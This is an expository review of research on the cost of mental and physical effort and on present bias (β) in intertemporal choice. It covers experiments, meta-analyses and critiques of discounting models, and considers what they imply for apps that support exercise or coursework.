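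Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between effort and lost time in mental work. One theory is that concentrating feels bad because it ties up mental resources that people could use for something else, even daydreaming. If so, an app could lower the burden of studying by blocking games. Otto and colleagues apply the theory to the N-back, a memory task in which people watch a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The effort cost of the task rises with N, but the value of daydreaming doesn't depend on N. The theory can explain this only if easier levels leave some room to daydream, and Otto and colleagues suspect that this makes it too flexible. Rival theories attribute the effort cost to how far people must update their beliefs, or to the energy needed to hold the brain in an unstable state. Researchers have not yet agreed on an explanation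 or on a working definition of mental effort.

### Fixed, linear and convex costs

Modellers write the cost of effort in three main ways. A fixed cost is the same for any amount of work in a time step. A linear cost rises in proportion to the work. A convex cost rises faster than the work, usually as the amount of work raised to a power above 1, so each extra hour feels worse than the one before.

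Suppose someone has six hours of work to do over three days and doesn't discount future effort. The numbers below are invented, and chosen so that working two hours a day has the same effort cost under all three forms.

| Form | Cost of working e hours in a day | Two hours on each of three days | Six hours on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6, if he works at all | 18 | 6 |
| Linear | 3e | 18 | 18 |
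| Convex | 1.5e² | 18 | 54 |

With a fixed burden he should cram, because he then bears it only once. With a linear cost he has no preference. With this convex cost, cramming triples the total, so he should spread the work evenly.

Discounting changes two of these answers. If tomorrow's costs weigh less than today's, the person with a linear cost leaves everything to the last day. The person with a convex cost compromises by doing a bit more each day. If his cost is effort to the power p, he does best when one more hour has the same discounted cost on every day, which means multiplying his hours each day by

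γ^(−1/(p−1)).

With γ = 0.9 per day and p = 2, he works 11% more each day than the day before. With p = 1.1, he works almost three times as much each day as the day before, so a mildly impatient person whose costs are nearly linear looks like someone who puts off most of the work until the end. A much less patient person, with γ = 0.81, also works 11% more each day if p = 3. An assistant that sees only the hours worked can't distinguish him from the person with γ = 0.9 and p = 2.

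Nofshin and colleagues use a fixed burden. Every session costs their shoulder patient the same, at any stage of recovery and however many he has already done. He can only exercise or skip, and a session moves him forward by one step at most, so he can't cram and the shape of the curve makes no difference. But the burdens do add up. If he needs ten weekly sessions and each is sure to bring progress, their formula for the value of pursuing the goal reduces to

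γ¹⁰ · G − b · (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ),

where G is the value of a healed shoulder and b is the burden of a session. With G = 10 and γ = 0.9, this is 3.49 − 6.51b. If quitting is worth nothing, he starts only when b is below 0.54. If a single session today were enough to heal the shoulder in ten weeks, he would put up with a burden of almost 3.5. This form suits a patient with a daily routine better than a student who can study for one hour or eight.

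### Putting a price on mental effort

Psychologists long assumed that people avoid mental work just as they avoid physical work. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no direct experimental test of this, so they ran six experiments. In the first, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card had a coloured number, and depending on the colour, they judged either whether the number was below five or whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so people who chose the second deck had to keep switching tasks. The researchers didn't tell participants about this difference.

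Participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other. They believed the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't trying to leave early. They also weren't just avoiding mistakes, since the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they had never noticed a difference between the decks still chose the easier one 71% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar figure, 65%, in a sample of 811 people. People with higher IQs avoided the demanding option slightly more, which suggests that people don't avoid mental work only because they are bad at it.

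These percentages show which deck people prefer, but not how much they dislike the other one. Under the noisy-choice formula, someone who picks the easier deck 68% of the time has α · d = 0.75, where d is the extra cost of the harder deck. That person may dislike switching a lot and choose carelessly, or dislike it only a little and choose carefully.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost in money. They had 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88 practise the N-back at several levels. Participants then chose between $2 for repeating a harder level and a smaller sum, at first $1, for repeating the easiest. The offer for the easiest level rose each time a participant chose the harder one and fell each time they chose the easiest. Each change was half the size of the last, so six choices were enough to find the sum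 at which the participant was indifferent, to within about two cents. The researchers then picked one of the choices at random, and the participant repeated the task they had chosen four times for real money. Pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on the score.

Younger adults found $0.98 for the 1-back as attractive as $2 for the 4-back, so they valued avoiding the extra effort at $1.02. Older adults valued it at $1.60. People wanted more money for harder levels even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and speed, and every level took the same time. Some people always chose the easy task, while others always chose the hard one. Otto and colleagues report that people will even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. They also describe a recent experiment on the wages people want for slightly different versions of the task, in which resisting distractors was one of the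 parts that raised those wages more.

A second experiment by Westbrook and colleagues, with 33 new participants, compared effort with delay. People who gave up more money to avoid effort also discounted delayed money more steeply, but one measure accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other, so a model needs separate parameters for effort and delay.

The results of the same experiment don't easily fit a model that subtracts a fixed burden from the reward. If the 3-back imposed a fixed burden, people should deduct the same amount from a large payment as from a small one, but they deducted $0.40 from an offer of $1 and $1.93 from an offer of $5. A fixed burden can still fit if people value money by its logarithm, since ln(1/0.60) is 0.51 and ln(5/3.07) is 0.49. But then going from $1 to $2 would have to be worth as much as going from $2 to $4, which is a strong assumption for such small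 sums. An assistant that learned the $0.40 deduction from small rewards and applied it to a $5 reward would overestimate how well that reward motivates people.

### Whether effort feels bad

People may avoid a task without finding it unpleasant, so choices are only indirect evidence of a felt cost. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at feelings directly by pooling 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people. All used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks people after a task how much effort it took and how frustrated they felt, among other things. For every extra point of average effort, average frustration was 0.85 points higher. The link held for varied and repetitive tasks, with and without feedback, and for people with and without a university education. Of the 15 characteristics the researchers checked, only continent made a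 difference to the link, which was weaker in Asia but still clear.

These are group averages, so they show that more effortful tasks are more frustrating, not that a given person feels worse whenever they try harder. Average frustration was only about 35 out of 100. Participants rarely earned more for doing well, and David and colleagues accept that effort might feel bad only when it goes unrewarded.

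Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) object in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. They also doubt that the studies included thinking that people had started of their own accord. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that such thinking feels better the more effort people put into it. Both objections weaken the claim that effort is unpleasant by nature. They matter less for an app that supports physiotherapy or coursework, where someone else usually sets the task.

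### How steeply the cost rises

The largest of these experiments on the curvature of effort costs used a dull physical task. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) recruited 9,861 online workers to alternately press the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker was paid a flat $1 and was randomly assigned to one of 18 groups with different incentives or messages.

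| Extra pay | Average points | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,521 | (used to fit the model) |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,893 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | (used to fit the model) |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,116 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | (used to fit the model) |

In the model, a worker chooses the number of points e that maximises

(m + w) · e − A · eᵖ / p,

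where w is the pay per point, m is any non-monetary reward for each point, such as a sense of duty or the fun of competing, and A sets the scale of the cost. The best choice is

e = ((m + w) / A)^(1/(p−1)).

DellaVigna and Pope estimate p at about 34. Multiplying the pay by ten therefore multiplies effort by only 10^(1/33), or about 1.07, which matches the rise from 2,029 to 2,175. The model has three unknowns and was fitted to three groups, so it was bound to fit them exactly. Its predictions for the other two pay rates are the real test, and both are within 1% of the actual results. A second method, which lets workers differ, gives a p of about 21.

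An exponent of 34 means that pressing 10% faster has about 25 times the effort cost. This probably reflects the limits of how fast fingers can move more than the effort cost of work in general, since a pilot study had suggested that nobody could physically score more than 3,500. The workers were choosing how fast to press for a fixed ten minutes, whereas a student choosing how many hours to revise is nowhere near such a limit. A planner that used this exponent for the student would predict that he spreads his revision almost perfectly evenly.

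Small rewards did not backfire in the experiment: paying 1 cent per 1,000 points raised effort by 24% compared with no extra pay. About 35% of the 208 academic experts who made forecasts had expected this payment to reduce effort. The result is reassuring for apps that offer token rewards, but it may not hold for tasks people enjoy, since few people would press two keys for pleasure.

### The disputed shape of the curve

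Even this much data doesn't determine the shape of the cost curve. DellaVigna and Pope also tried an exponential cost, under which effort responds less to pay as effort rises. It fitted the same three groups exactly and made much the same prediction for the 4-cent group. For mental effort, *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* says that research has not yet established which function best relates effort to cost.

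Mental effort has no natural unit. Westbrook and colleagues found that the value of a reward falls roughly linearly as N rises in the N-back task, but N only labels the task's level. When the younger adults rated their effort from 0 to 21, their average rose from 6.7 on the 1-back to 15.5 on the 4-back, then levelled off, at 15.6 on the 6-back. Plotted against these ratings, the same costs curve sharply upwards. A modeller who calls the cost curve linear or convex therefore has to say which measure of effort is on the horizontal axis, just as a discount rate needs a unit of time.

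This also makes it hard to say whether physical and mental effort have the same cost curve. David and colleagues cite Matthews and colleagues (2023), who found that people make decisions about the two kinds of effort in computationally similar ways. David and colleagues also note that people's results on different effort-choice tasks correlate only weakly, so someone who avoids one kind of effort may not avoid another. Age may also affect the two kinds differently. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a meta-analysis, found no significant effect of age on effort preferences overall, but some evidence of an effect for mental effort, based on few studies. For now, the safest choice is probably to use the same formula for both kinds of effort and estimate the burden of each separately.

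### The effort paradox

Westbrook and colleagues never offered the harder task for less money, so their procedure could not have detected anyone who preferred the harder task. They acknowledge this and suggest that some people might find the 1-back boring enough to pay for something harder. Other experiments did find such people. Seven of Kool and colleagues' 43 participants did not favour the easier deck. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, participants were fairly indifferent between two similar levels of demand, and some preferred the harder one.

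People tend to avoid effort, yet some seem to enjoy it some of the time, which Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola named the "effort paradox" in a 2018 review. Millions of people play chess, for example. People also tend to value a result more if they worked for it, as with furniture they assembled themselves. Effort can also become attractive through experience. In one experiment that David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times for a reward, and five others only once. The first group later worked harder at an unrelated task, pressing a lever.

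David and colleagues reply that people enjoy chess despite the effort, not because of it. The rewards of winning, improving and feeling competent outweigh the effort. People who like thinking may value these rewards more, or get them more often because they are good at it. This explanation is plausible and fits their finding that more effort went with more frustration, even in tasks with motivating features such as feedback or real-world consequences. But it is hard to test, because taking the effort out of chess would also take away the sense of mastery. David and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may struggle to distinguish a weaker dislike of effort from a stronger reward for it.

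DellaVigna and Pope's equation includes a reward m for each point as well as a cost of effort. They needed the reward to explain why people with no extra pay pressed the keys 1,521 times. Nofshin and colleagues' model includes only a burden, which is always a loss, so an assistant that uses it can misjudge what a person wants. For example, a patient might value a healed shoulder at 2 but enjoy his exercises and never miss one. If the app fixes the burden at 2 and the discount factor γ at 0.9 per week, it can explain a session ten weeks before the benefit only by inferring that he values a healed shoulder at 5.7 or more. An app that can lower its estimate of the burden towards zero will make a smaller mistake, but it still can't predict that he will carry on after the shoulder has healed.

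A model that treats effort only as a burden can also lead to the wrong help. Suppose a hard session has an effort cost of 2 for a patient and gives him 1 in pride, while a lighter session has an effort cost of 1.25 and gives him no pride. This model rates the lighter session as 0.75 better, but for him it is 0.25 worse. Similarly, Bijleveld says in an article from Radboud University that generative AI can save people a lot of annoying mental work, but that the results will feel less rewarding because they took less effort.

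Finally, treating the burden as constant leaves out learning. Nofshin and colleagues assume that the effect of an intervention has worn off by the next time step. If people respond as the rats did, rewarding a few hard sessions early on could make later ones easier to face, and their planner would undervalue those early rewards. But the rat experiment measured only behaviour, so the rats may have found the lever just as unpleasant and pressed it anyway.

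## How strong present bias is in experiments

Present bias makes people break their plans, but effort costs alone don't, because people can allow for them in advance. β measures how strong present bias is. If δ is close to 1, a present-biased person does an unpleasant task now only when its later benefit is more than 1/β times its effort cost. The benefit must therefore exceed the effort cost by about 11% when β = 0.9, and by 100% when β = 0.5.

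Mild present bias therefore matters only for tasks that are barely worth doing. The shoulder patient values recovery at 10, with a burden of 2 per session and a weekly discount factor of 0.9. One session today brings him a discounted benefit of 3.49, so present bias would stop him only if β were below 0.57. If the burden were 3.3, a β of 0.9 would be enough to stop him.

### Estimates from money

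Psychologists often estimate the hyperbolic discount rate k with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby, Petry and Bickel used in *Heroin Addicts Have Higher Discount Rates for Delayed Rewards Than Non-Drug-Using Controls* (1999). It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Each choice has one value of k at which a person would be indifferent. For $50 today or $80 in 60 days, that value is (80/50 − 1)/60, or 0.01 per day. Someone who takes the $50 has a higher k, and someone who waits has a lower one, so the full set of answers narrows k to a small range. Kirby and colleagues found an average k of about 0.025 per day among heroin users and 0.013 among the controls. At those rates, a delayed reward loses half its value after 40 days for the heroin users and 77 days for the controls.

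The smaller sum in the questionnaire is always available today, so the answers can't show directly whether someone would reverse his choice if both payments were further away. Economists need to know this to estimate β. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) describes the usual way to find out. A researcher asks which sum today is as good as $50 in a month, and then which sum in a month is as good as $50 in two months. If the answers are $45 and $48, the person's monthly δ is 48/50, or 0.96, and his β is 45/48, or 0.94.

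This calculation assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to him. If the fiftieth dollar is worth less than the first, the researcher will mistake some of that difference for impatience. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) introduced a method that estimates both impatience and the falling value of extra dollars from the same choices. Participants divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for later earns interest. Their response to different interest rates shows how much they like to spread money across the two dates. Researchers estimate δ by changing the length of the delay, and β by comparing choices where the earlier date is today with choices where it is in the future.

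Andreoni and Sprenger also tried to make later payments as reliable and convenient as early ones. They gave each of their 97 student participants a business card to use if a payment failed to arrive, and split the participation fee so that everyone received something on both dates. With these precautions, they found almost no present bias.

One possible reason is that "today" was not soon enough, since the students received same-day payments in their mailboxes by 5 p.m. *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, compared payments made immediately after the session with payments made at the close of business that day. It found present bias only with the immediate payments.

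### Work instead of money

People rarely spend money the moment they receive it, which is one reason some economists doubt that these experiments measure impatience. But people feel the effort of work while they do it, so Augenblick and colleagues had students in Berkeley choose when to work. The tasks were copying out blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute.

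In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers. They did this at five exchange rates, with one task in week 3 replacing between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 2. Participants then had to carry out one of their decisions, which the researchers picked at random. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, however they divided the work. They also had to do ten tasks of each kind every week, so nobody could avoid logging in, and everyone knew how tedious the work was before choosing.

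Of the 102 people who started, 90 finished, and the main analysis covers 80. When choosing in advance, they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the sooner week. When that week came, they assigned it 24.1, about 9% fewer.

Turning this change into an estimate of β requires a model of effort costs. If a person does e₁ tasks in the sooner week and e₂ in the later one, the model predicts

(e₁ + 10) / (e₂ + 10) = (B · δ⁷ / R)^(1/(p−1)),

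where B is β if the sooner week has arrived and 1 if it hasn't, δ is the daily discount factor, R is the number of sooner tasks that one later task replaces, and p is the power to which effort is raised in the cost function. The tens stand for the compulsory tasks.

Augenblick and colleagues estimate β at 0.888, p at 1.59 and δ at about 1. With 50 tasks to divide between two weeks at an even exchange rate, someone with these parameters would plan 25 for each week, but do only about 21.5 in the first once it arrived. The β implied by this change of plan depends heavily on p. If p were 3, it would be 0.67.

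Seventy-five of these people also divided sums of $20 between dates three or six weeks apart. Their β for money was 0.974, or 0.988 when the researchers used only the three-week delays. Participants received the sooner payment in cash in the laboratory, so a delay in receiving "today's" money can't explain why present bias was so weak in this group. They were significantly more present-biased about work than about money.

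*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) found a somewhat stronger bias. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. They also wanted 4 to 12% fewer tasks if they had just finished some. An app that asks people about next week's exercises may therefore find them less willing right after a session than before it.

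Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for money as well as food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that students took 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the sooner date when they chose on that day rather than in advance. Poorer people may have more reason to spend money as soon as they get it, which would make a payment today closer to consumption today. This would fit both the Berkeley and the Chinese results, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

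### Choices that are certain to count

Most of these experiments carry out only one of a participant's many choices, so any single choice is unlikely to count. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) tested whether this makes people look less present-biased than they are. Online workers divided 360 short counting tasks between two consecutive Wednesdays. They chose once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, and 180 of them completed the study.

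When each choice had a 10% chance of counting, Reddinger estimated β at 0.895, similar to the Berkeley result. When the Wednesday choice was certain to count, the estimate was 0.281. At that value, a person would do a task now only if its later benefit were more than three and a half times its immediate effort cost.

This striking result comes from a single experiment, and the estimate's standard error is 0.19, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.65. Reddinger also had to use the δ and effort-cost shape estimated from the group with uncertain choices, because the group with certain choices faced only one exchange rate that counted.

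It is also unclear whether certainty itself made the difference. A third group knew the exchange rate but had only a 50% chance that their Wednesday choice would count. Their β was 0.336, statistically indistinguishable from 0.281. Still, a patient deciding whether to exercise this evening knows his choice will count, so if this result replicated, it would matter a great deal for models of him.

### Estimates from saving and debt

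Some economists estimate β from people's finances instead of from experiments. Many households save for retirement while also carrying expensive credit card debt. This is hard to explain with a single exponential discount rate, because a household patient enough to build up the savings wouldn't run up the debt. A household with a δ near 1 and a low β might do both, because it plans patiently and puts money where it's hard to reach, but overspends the money it can easily get to.

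In *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (2023), Laibson, Lee and colleagues turned this idea into a structural model, which simulates decisions under explicit assumptions about preferences and circumstances. Their simulated households face uncertain incomes and can hold cash, less accessible assets and card debt. For each of four age groups, the researchers calculated four figures from real data: the share of households with card debt, the average debt, and the average wealth of households with and without card debt. They then looked for the preferences that brought the simulation closest to all 16 figures, and the best match had a β of 0.50 and a δ of 0.99.

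Estimates of present bias depend heavily on the model's other assumptions. In an earlier version of the study, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007) estimated a short-term discount rate of 40% a year and a long-term rate of 4.3%. When they also estimated how strongly people dislike risk, the short-term rate fell to 15% and the long-term rate to 3.8%. If the model uses one-year steps, these pairs correspond to a β of roughly 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. They rejected a constant discount rate in almost all their specifications, so the evidence that people are more impatient in the short term than in the long term is stronger than the evidence for any particular value of β.

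### Averages across studies

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. About 77% were below 1. In a model that lets the true β differ between studies, the average was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for work. A simpler average that gives precise estimates more weight was 0.99, because many of the most precise ones come from money experiments that found almost no bias.

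Such averages are too low if researchers publish evidence of present bias but not other results. Imai and colleagues checked for this by comparing precise and imprecise estimates. Without selective reporting, both kinds should have roughly the same average, with the imprecise ones more scattered. If researchers hold back results that show no bias, the published imprecise estimates will tend to have a low β. One can then fit a line through the data to predict what a study with no sampling error would find.

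For work, this prediction was 0.993, or almost no present bias. Two other corrections gave 0.904 and 0.927, and Imai and colleagues conclude that β for work is about 0.90 to 0.93. Some disagreement is unsurprising with only 24 estimates for work, from nine studies. Strongly biased groups might also be harder to measure precisely, which would produce the same pattern without any selective reporting.

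*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) covers 62 papers that estimate β by any method, not just convex time budgets. The average β was 0.82 for money, or 0.87 after a correction for selective reporting, and 0.66 for other rewards such as food, work and health. A minority of very low estimates pulled the average for money down. The median for money was 0.96, which is much milder present bias, and 36% of the money estimates did not differ significantly from 1.

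*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is larger, covering 86 studies, and its estimates are closer to 1. After correction, β is 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for work than for money, but weaker than for rewards that people consume immediately. Reddinger reports that the average β for work in this meta-analysis is 0.82, from 12 studies including his own.

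For each main estimate, the table shows how much extra benefit a present-biased person needs before doing a task now, assuming δ is close to 1.

| Source | What people chose | β | Extra benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, average | Money | 0.98 | 2% |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 average | Money | 0.94 | 7% |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Work | 0.89 | 13% |
| Imai and colleagues, average before correction | Work | 0.88 | 14% |
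| Augenblick and Rabin | Work | 0.83 | 20% |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 average | Rewards other than money | 0.75 | 33% |
| Laibson and colleagues | Saving and card debt | 0.50 | 100% |
| Reddinger | Work, with a choice certain to count | 0.28 | 256% |

The estimates of β for work are the most relevant to an app that helps with exercises or coursework, and most of them lie between 0.8 and 0.93. An app that used a β from money experiments would probably predict too few broken plans.

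Some of the remaining variation depends on who takes part and how the experiment is run. In the 2021 meta-analysis, Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias in the general adult population than among university students, and in Europe than in North America. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no significant difference. Imai and colleagues found that β for money was about 0.03 to 0.05 lower when participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session instead of later that day, which fits the Kenyan result. They also found weaker bias in field experiments than in laboratories. Their full collection covers 29 countries, but about a third of the studies used data from the United States. Many design choices affect the estimates, and Cheung (2024) concludes that there is no gold standard for measuring time preferences.

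### Using the estimates in a model

Modellers need δ as well as β, and the unit of time matters for δ too. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025), a study of how simulated people give up on tasks, describes a β of about 0.5 to 0.9 and a δ of about 0.90 to 0.99 as realistic, but doesn't give a unit of time for δ. If a step is a day, a δ of 0.90 removes more than half of a reward's value in a week. Augenblick and colleagues found a daily δ close to 1 for work and about 0.998 for money, which removes only about 1.4% of the money's value in a week.

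There is also some evidence on how quickly present bias fades with delay. Imai and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Augenblick varied the delay and found that a few hours reduced present bias substantially. According to Reddinger, most of the effect was gone after two days. A model with weekly steps would miss most of this change.

### Differences between people

People varied widely around the average β of 0.89. When Augenblick and colleagues estimated β for each person's choices about work, the standard deviation was 0.20. About 56% of people were present-biased, but 29% were future-biased, meaning they took on more work when the day came than they had planned. In choices about money, 33% were present-biased and 17% future-biased. Each estimate for work rests on only 20 choices, so some of this variation is probably noise. An assistant that assumed the average β for every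 user would still predict that some people will put off work they would actually do early.

A person's β for money does not reliably predict his work habits. In the Berkeley group, the correlation between present bias about money and about work was −0.05, so people who were present-biased about money were not generally more likely to put off work. When the researchers added the second half of the experiment and classified people simply as present-biased or not, the correlation was a modest 0.24. Among the Chinese students, present bias for money and for food was moderately correlated. An assistant should probably estimate β from the kind of task it is meant to help with.

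A person's β can be stable over time even if their choices are inconsistent. The Berkeley experiment allows a short test of this stability, because participants repeated the whole procedure in weeks 4 to 6. They again moved work away from the present, but less than before. The average shift was 2.5 tasks in the first half and 1.6 over both halves, which implies about 0.7 in the second. Augenblick and colleagues report similar conclusions about β when they include both halves. Even so, people may become more consistent as they get used to a task, in which case an app that estimated β in a patient's first week might intervene too often later.

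These measures predict everyday behaviour with mixed success. Tannira and Bettencourt describe discount rates from experiments as weak predictors outside the laboratory, but the Chinese students' time preferences predicted how much alcohol they drank and how well they did at school. Akagi and Kurashima cite two field studies in which δ was at least as useful as β. In one, δ was more strongly related than β to people's credit scores and defaults. In the other, which followed trainee truck drivers, adding δ to β improved predictions of smoking, credit scores, body mass index and job performance. A model that fixes δ at 1 to focus on present bias may therefore discard useful information.

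### How well people foresee their own bias

People can fall between O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive and sophisticated types. Augenblick and Rabin asked participants to predict how much work they would later choose to do, then compared the predictions with their actual choices. They estimate that people understood only 9 to 18% of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 would therefore expect to behave as if their β were about 0.97 or 0.98.

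Someone who foresees only 18% of his bias may do no better than someone who foresees none of it. In the earlier example, a job's cost rises by 10% a week until a deadline in week 20. A person with a β of 0.9 who foresees 18% of his bias expects his β next week to be about 0.98. With that β he would do the job at once, because 0.98 × 1.1 is more than 1, so he trusts himself to do it next week. But his β today is 0.9, and 0.9 × 1.1 is less than 1, so he puts the job off. He repeats this every week until the deadline, just as a completely naive person would.

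People seem to recognise present bias more clearly in others than in themselves. Fedyk asked participants in a work experiment to predict their own choices and the average choices of the other participants. They showed virtually no awareness of their own present bias, but expected it in others. So people may misjudge themselves more from overconfidence than from ignorance of how people behave. An app might do better to show users how often people with similar plans follow through than to ask them whether they will.

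Gym contracts also suggest present bias. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, which cost them over $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. The simplest explanation is that they naively expected to go more often.

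DellaVigna and Malmendier think that members overestimated their future self-control, both in going to the gym and in cancelling. A sophisticated person might also choose a flat fee to encourage himself to go, because it makes each extra visit free. But that doesn't explain why people on the monthly contract, who paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a whole year.

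### Why demand for commitment is a poor measure

A sophisticated person with present bias should want to limit his own later choices, for example by agreeing to a penalty for skipping the gym, so researchers have used demand for such commitments as a sign of present bias. In week 4 of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues let participants decide whether the choice they made in advance or the one they would make on the day would be more likely to count.

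When neither option cost anything, 59% of participants favoured committing to their advance choice over staying flexible. They had earlier moved an average of 3.6 tasks away from the present, compared with 0.9 among the rest, so the demand for commitment partly reflected present bias. But that demand was very weak. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91% preferred flexibility, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90% preferred commitment. Augenblick and colleagues caution that their procedure may not have been suited to detecting small differences in price.

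Carrera and colleagues raise a more serious doubt in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many accepted a contract that penalised them for going too rarely, but about half of those people also accepted one that penalised them for going too often. Someone trying to overcome present bias about exercise has no obvious reason to want both. Some people may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, or agreed because the offer sounded sensible. Accepting a contract also had little connection with more direct measures of time inconsistency.

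When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. If self-knowledge drove demand, we would expect demand to rise. The fall may be because people who know themselves better realise they would often miss the target and pay the penalty.

A patient's refusal of a commitment is just as hard to interpret. He may turn down a penalty for missed exercises because he has no present bias, because he has it but doesn't know it, or because he wants to stay free to rest if his shoulder hurts. If most people foresee less than a fifth of their bias, many who refuse will need help. An app can get better evidence by asking a patient on Sunday how many sessions he wants to do on Wednesday, then letting him choose again on Wednesday.

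## Whether discounting experiments measure impatience at all

Many estimates of discounting rest on the inference that people whose choices between earlier and later payments follow a hyperbolic curve must have hyperbolic preferences. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire relies entirely on this inference, because its k just describes the curve that best fits the answers. But factors other than impatience can produce the same curve, and an app that mistook one of them for impatience could offer the wrong help.

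### Cutting a delay in half

Suppose someone values $100 in a year at $80 today. He also values $100 in six months at $85 today, and $100 in twelve months at $85 in six months. Together, his two half-year answers make the $100 in a year worth only $72.25 today, so he discounts the year more when he considers it in two parts. Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, calls this subadditive discounting. It doesn't fit any discount function, hyperbolic or not, because under a discount function the weights for the two halves of the year multiply to give the weight for the whole.

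This person discounts the second half-year exactly as much as the first, so he isn't more patient about distant dates and has no reason to reverse his preferences. But a researcher who asked only about delays starting today would find that he discounts at 28% a year over six months and 20% over twelve, and might fit a hyperbola.

Read ran three choice experiments and found strong subadditivity but no decline in impatience. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, had people name the sum that would make two options equally good. They also found strong subadditivity, along with weak evidence that impatience declined, but thought subadditivity alone might explain all their results.

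Defenders of present bias can reply that a person may be both subadditive and present-biased. To detect present bias, a researcher has to keep the interval's length fixed and change only when it starts.

### Comparing options without discounting them

Discounting models assume that people give each option a value and pick the one with the higher value. People may instead compare amount with amount and date with date. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 2003 that they ignore differences that look small. Someone choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days sees two similar delays, so he decides by the amounts and waits for the $110. If the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, the delays look quite different, so he may take the $100, reversing his preference without discounting anything. Rubinstein argued that economists could reject hyperbolic discounting just as easily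 with the kind of evidence they use to reject exponential discounting.

In 2015, Ericson and colleagues tested simple comparison rules on choices they had not used to fit the models. The rules predicted these choices better than exponential or hyperbolic discounting did. One of the researchers was Laibson, whose work had made β popular in economics. The best rules used differences in amount and delay, in absolute terms and as percentages. Comparing delays as percentages can produce a preference reversal by itself, because a one-day difference is 200% of the average delay when the choice is between today and tomorrow, but only 3% when it is between day 30 and day 31.

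Scholten and Read, in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, add that an interval sometimes counts for more when people consider it whole than when they divide it. This is the opposite of subadditivity, and they take the two patterns together as evidence that people compare options rather than valuing each separately.

An assistant that only has to predict choices about money might reasonably use such a rule. But the rule doesn't show how much a later benefit matters to the person, so it gives the assistant little basis for deciding which choices are mistakes.

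### Doubt about the later payment

An immediate payment is certain, while a later one might never arrive. Sozou showed that this doubt can produce a hyperbolic discount curve. Reddinger describes a 1995 experiment by Keren and Roelofsma that tested the idea with hypothetical money. When the payments were certain, 82% of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37% preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30. When each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, the figures were 39% and 33%. Making the payments uncertain therefore removed most of the extra preference for immediate payment.

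This may help explain why Andreoni and Sprenger found almost no present bias after making later payments more reliable. But doubt doesn't explain the whole hyperbolic curve. In one experiment in *Complexity and Time*, people chose between food delivery vouchers that became valid on different dates but all appeared in their accounts within ten hours. The risk of not receiving a voucher was therefore the same for every date, yet the choices still followed a hyperbolic pattern.

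For work, adding risk may hide real present bias. In both versions of Reddinger's paper, estimated present bias was much stronger when the choice was certain to count than when it had a 10% chance of counting. The estimates of β changed considerably between versions, from 0.58 (certain) and 1.01 (10% chance) in August 2024 to 0.28 and 0.90 in the later version.

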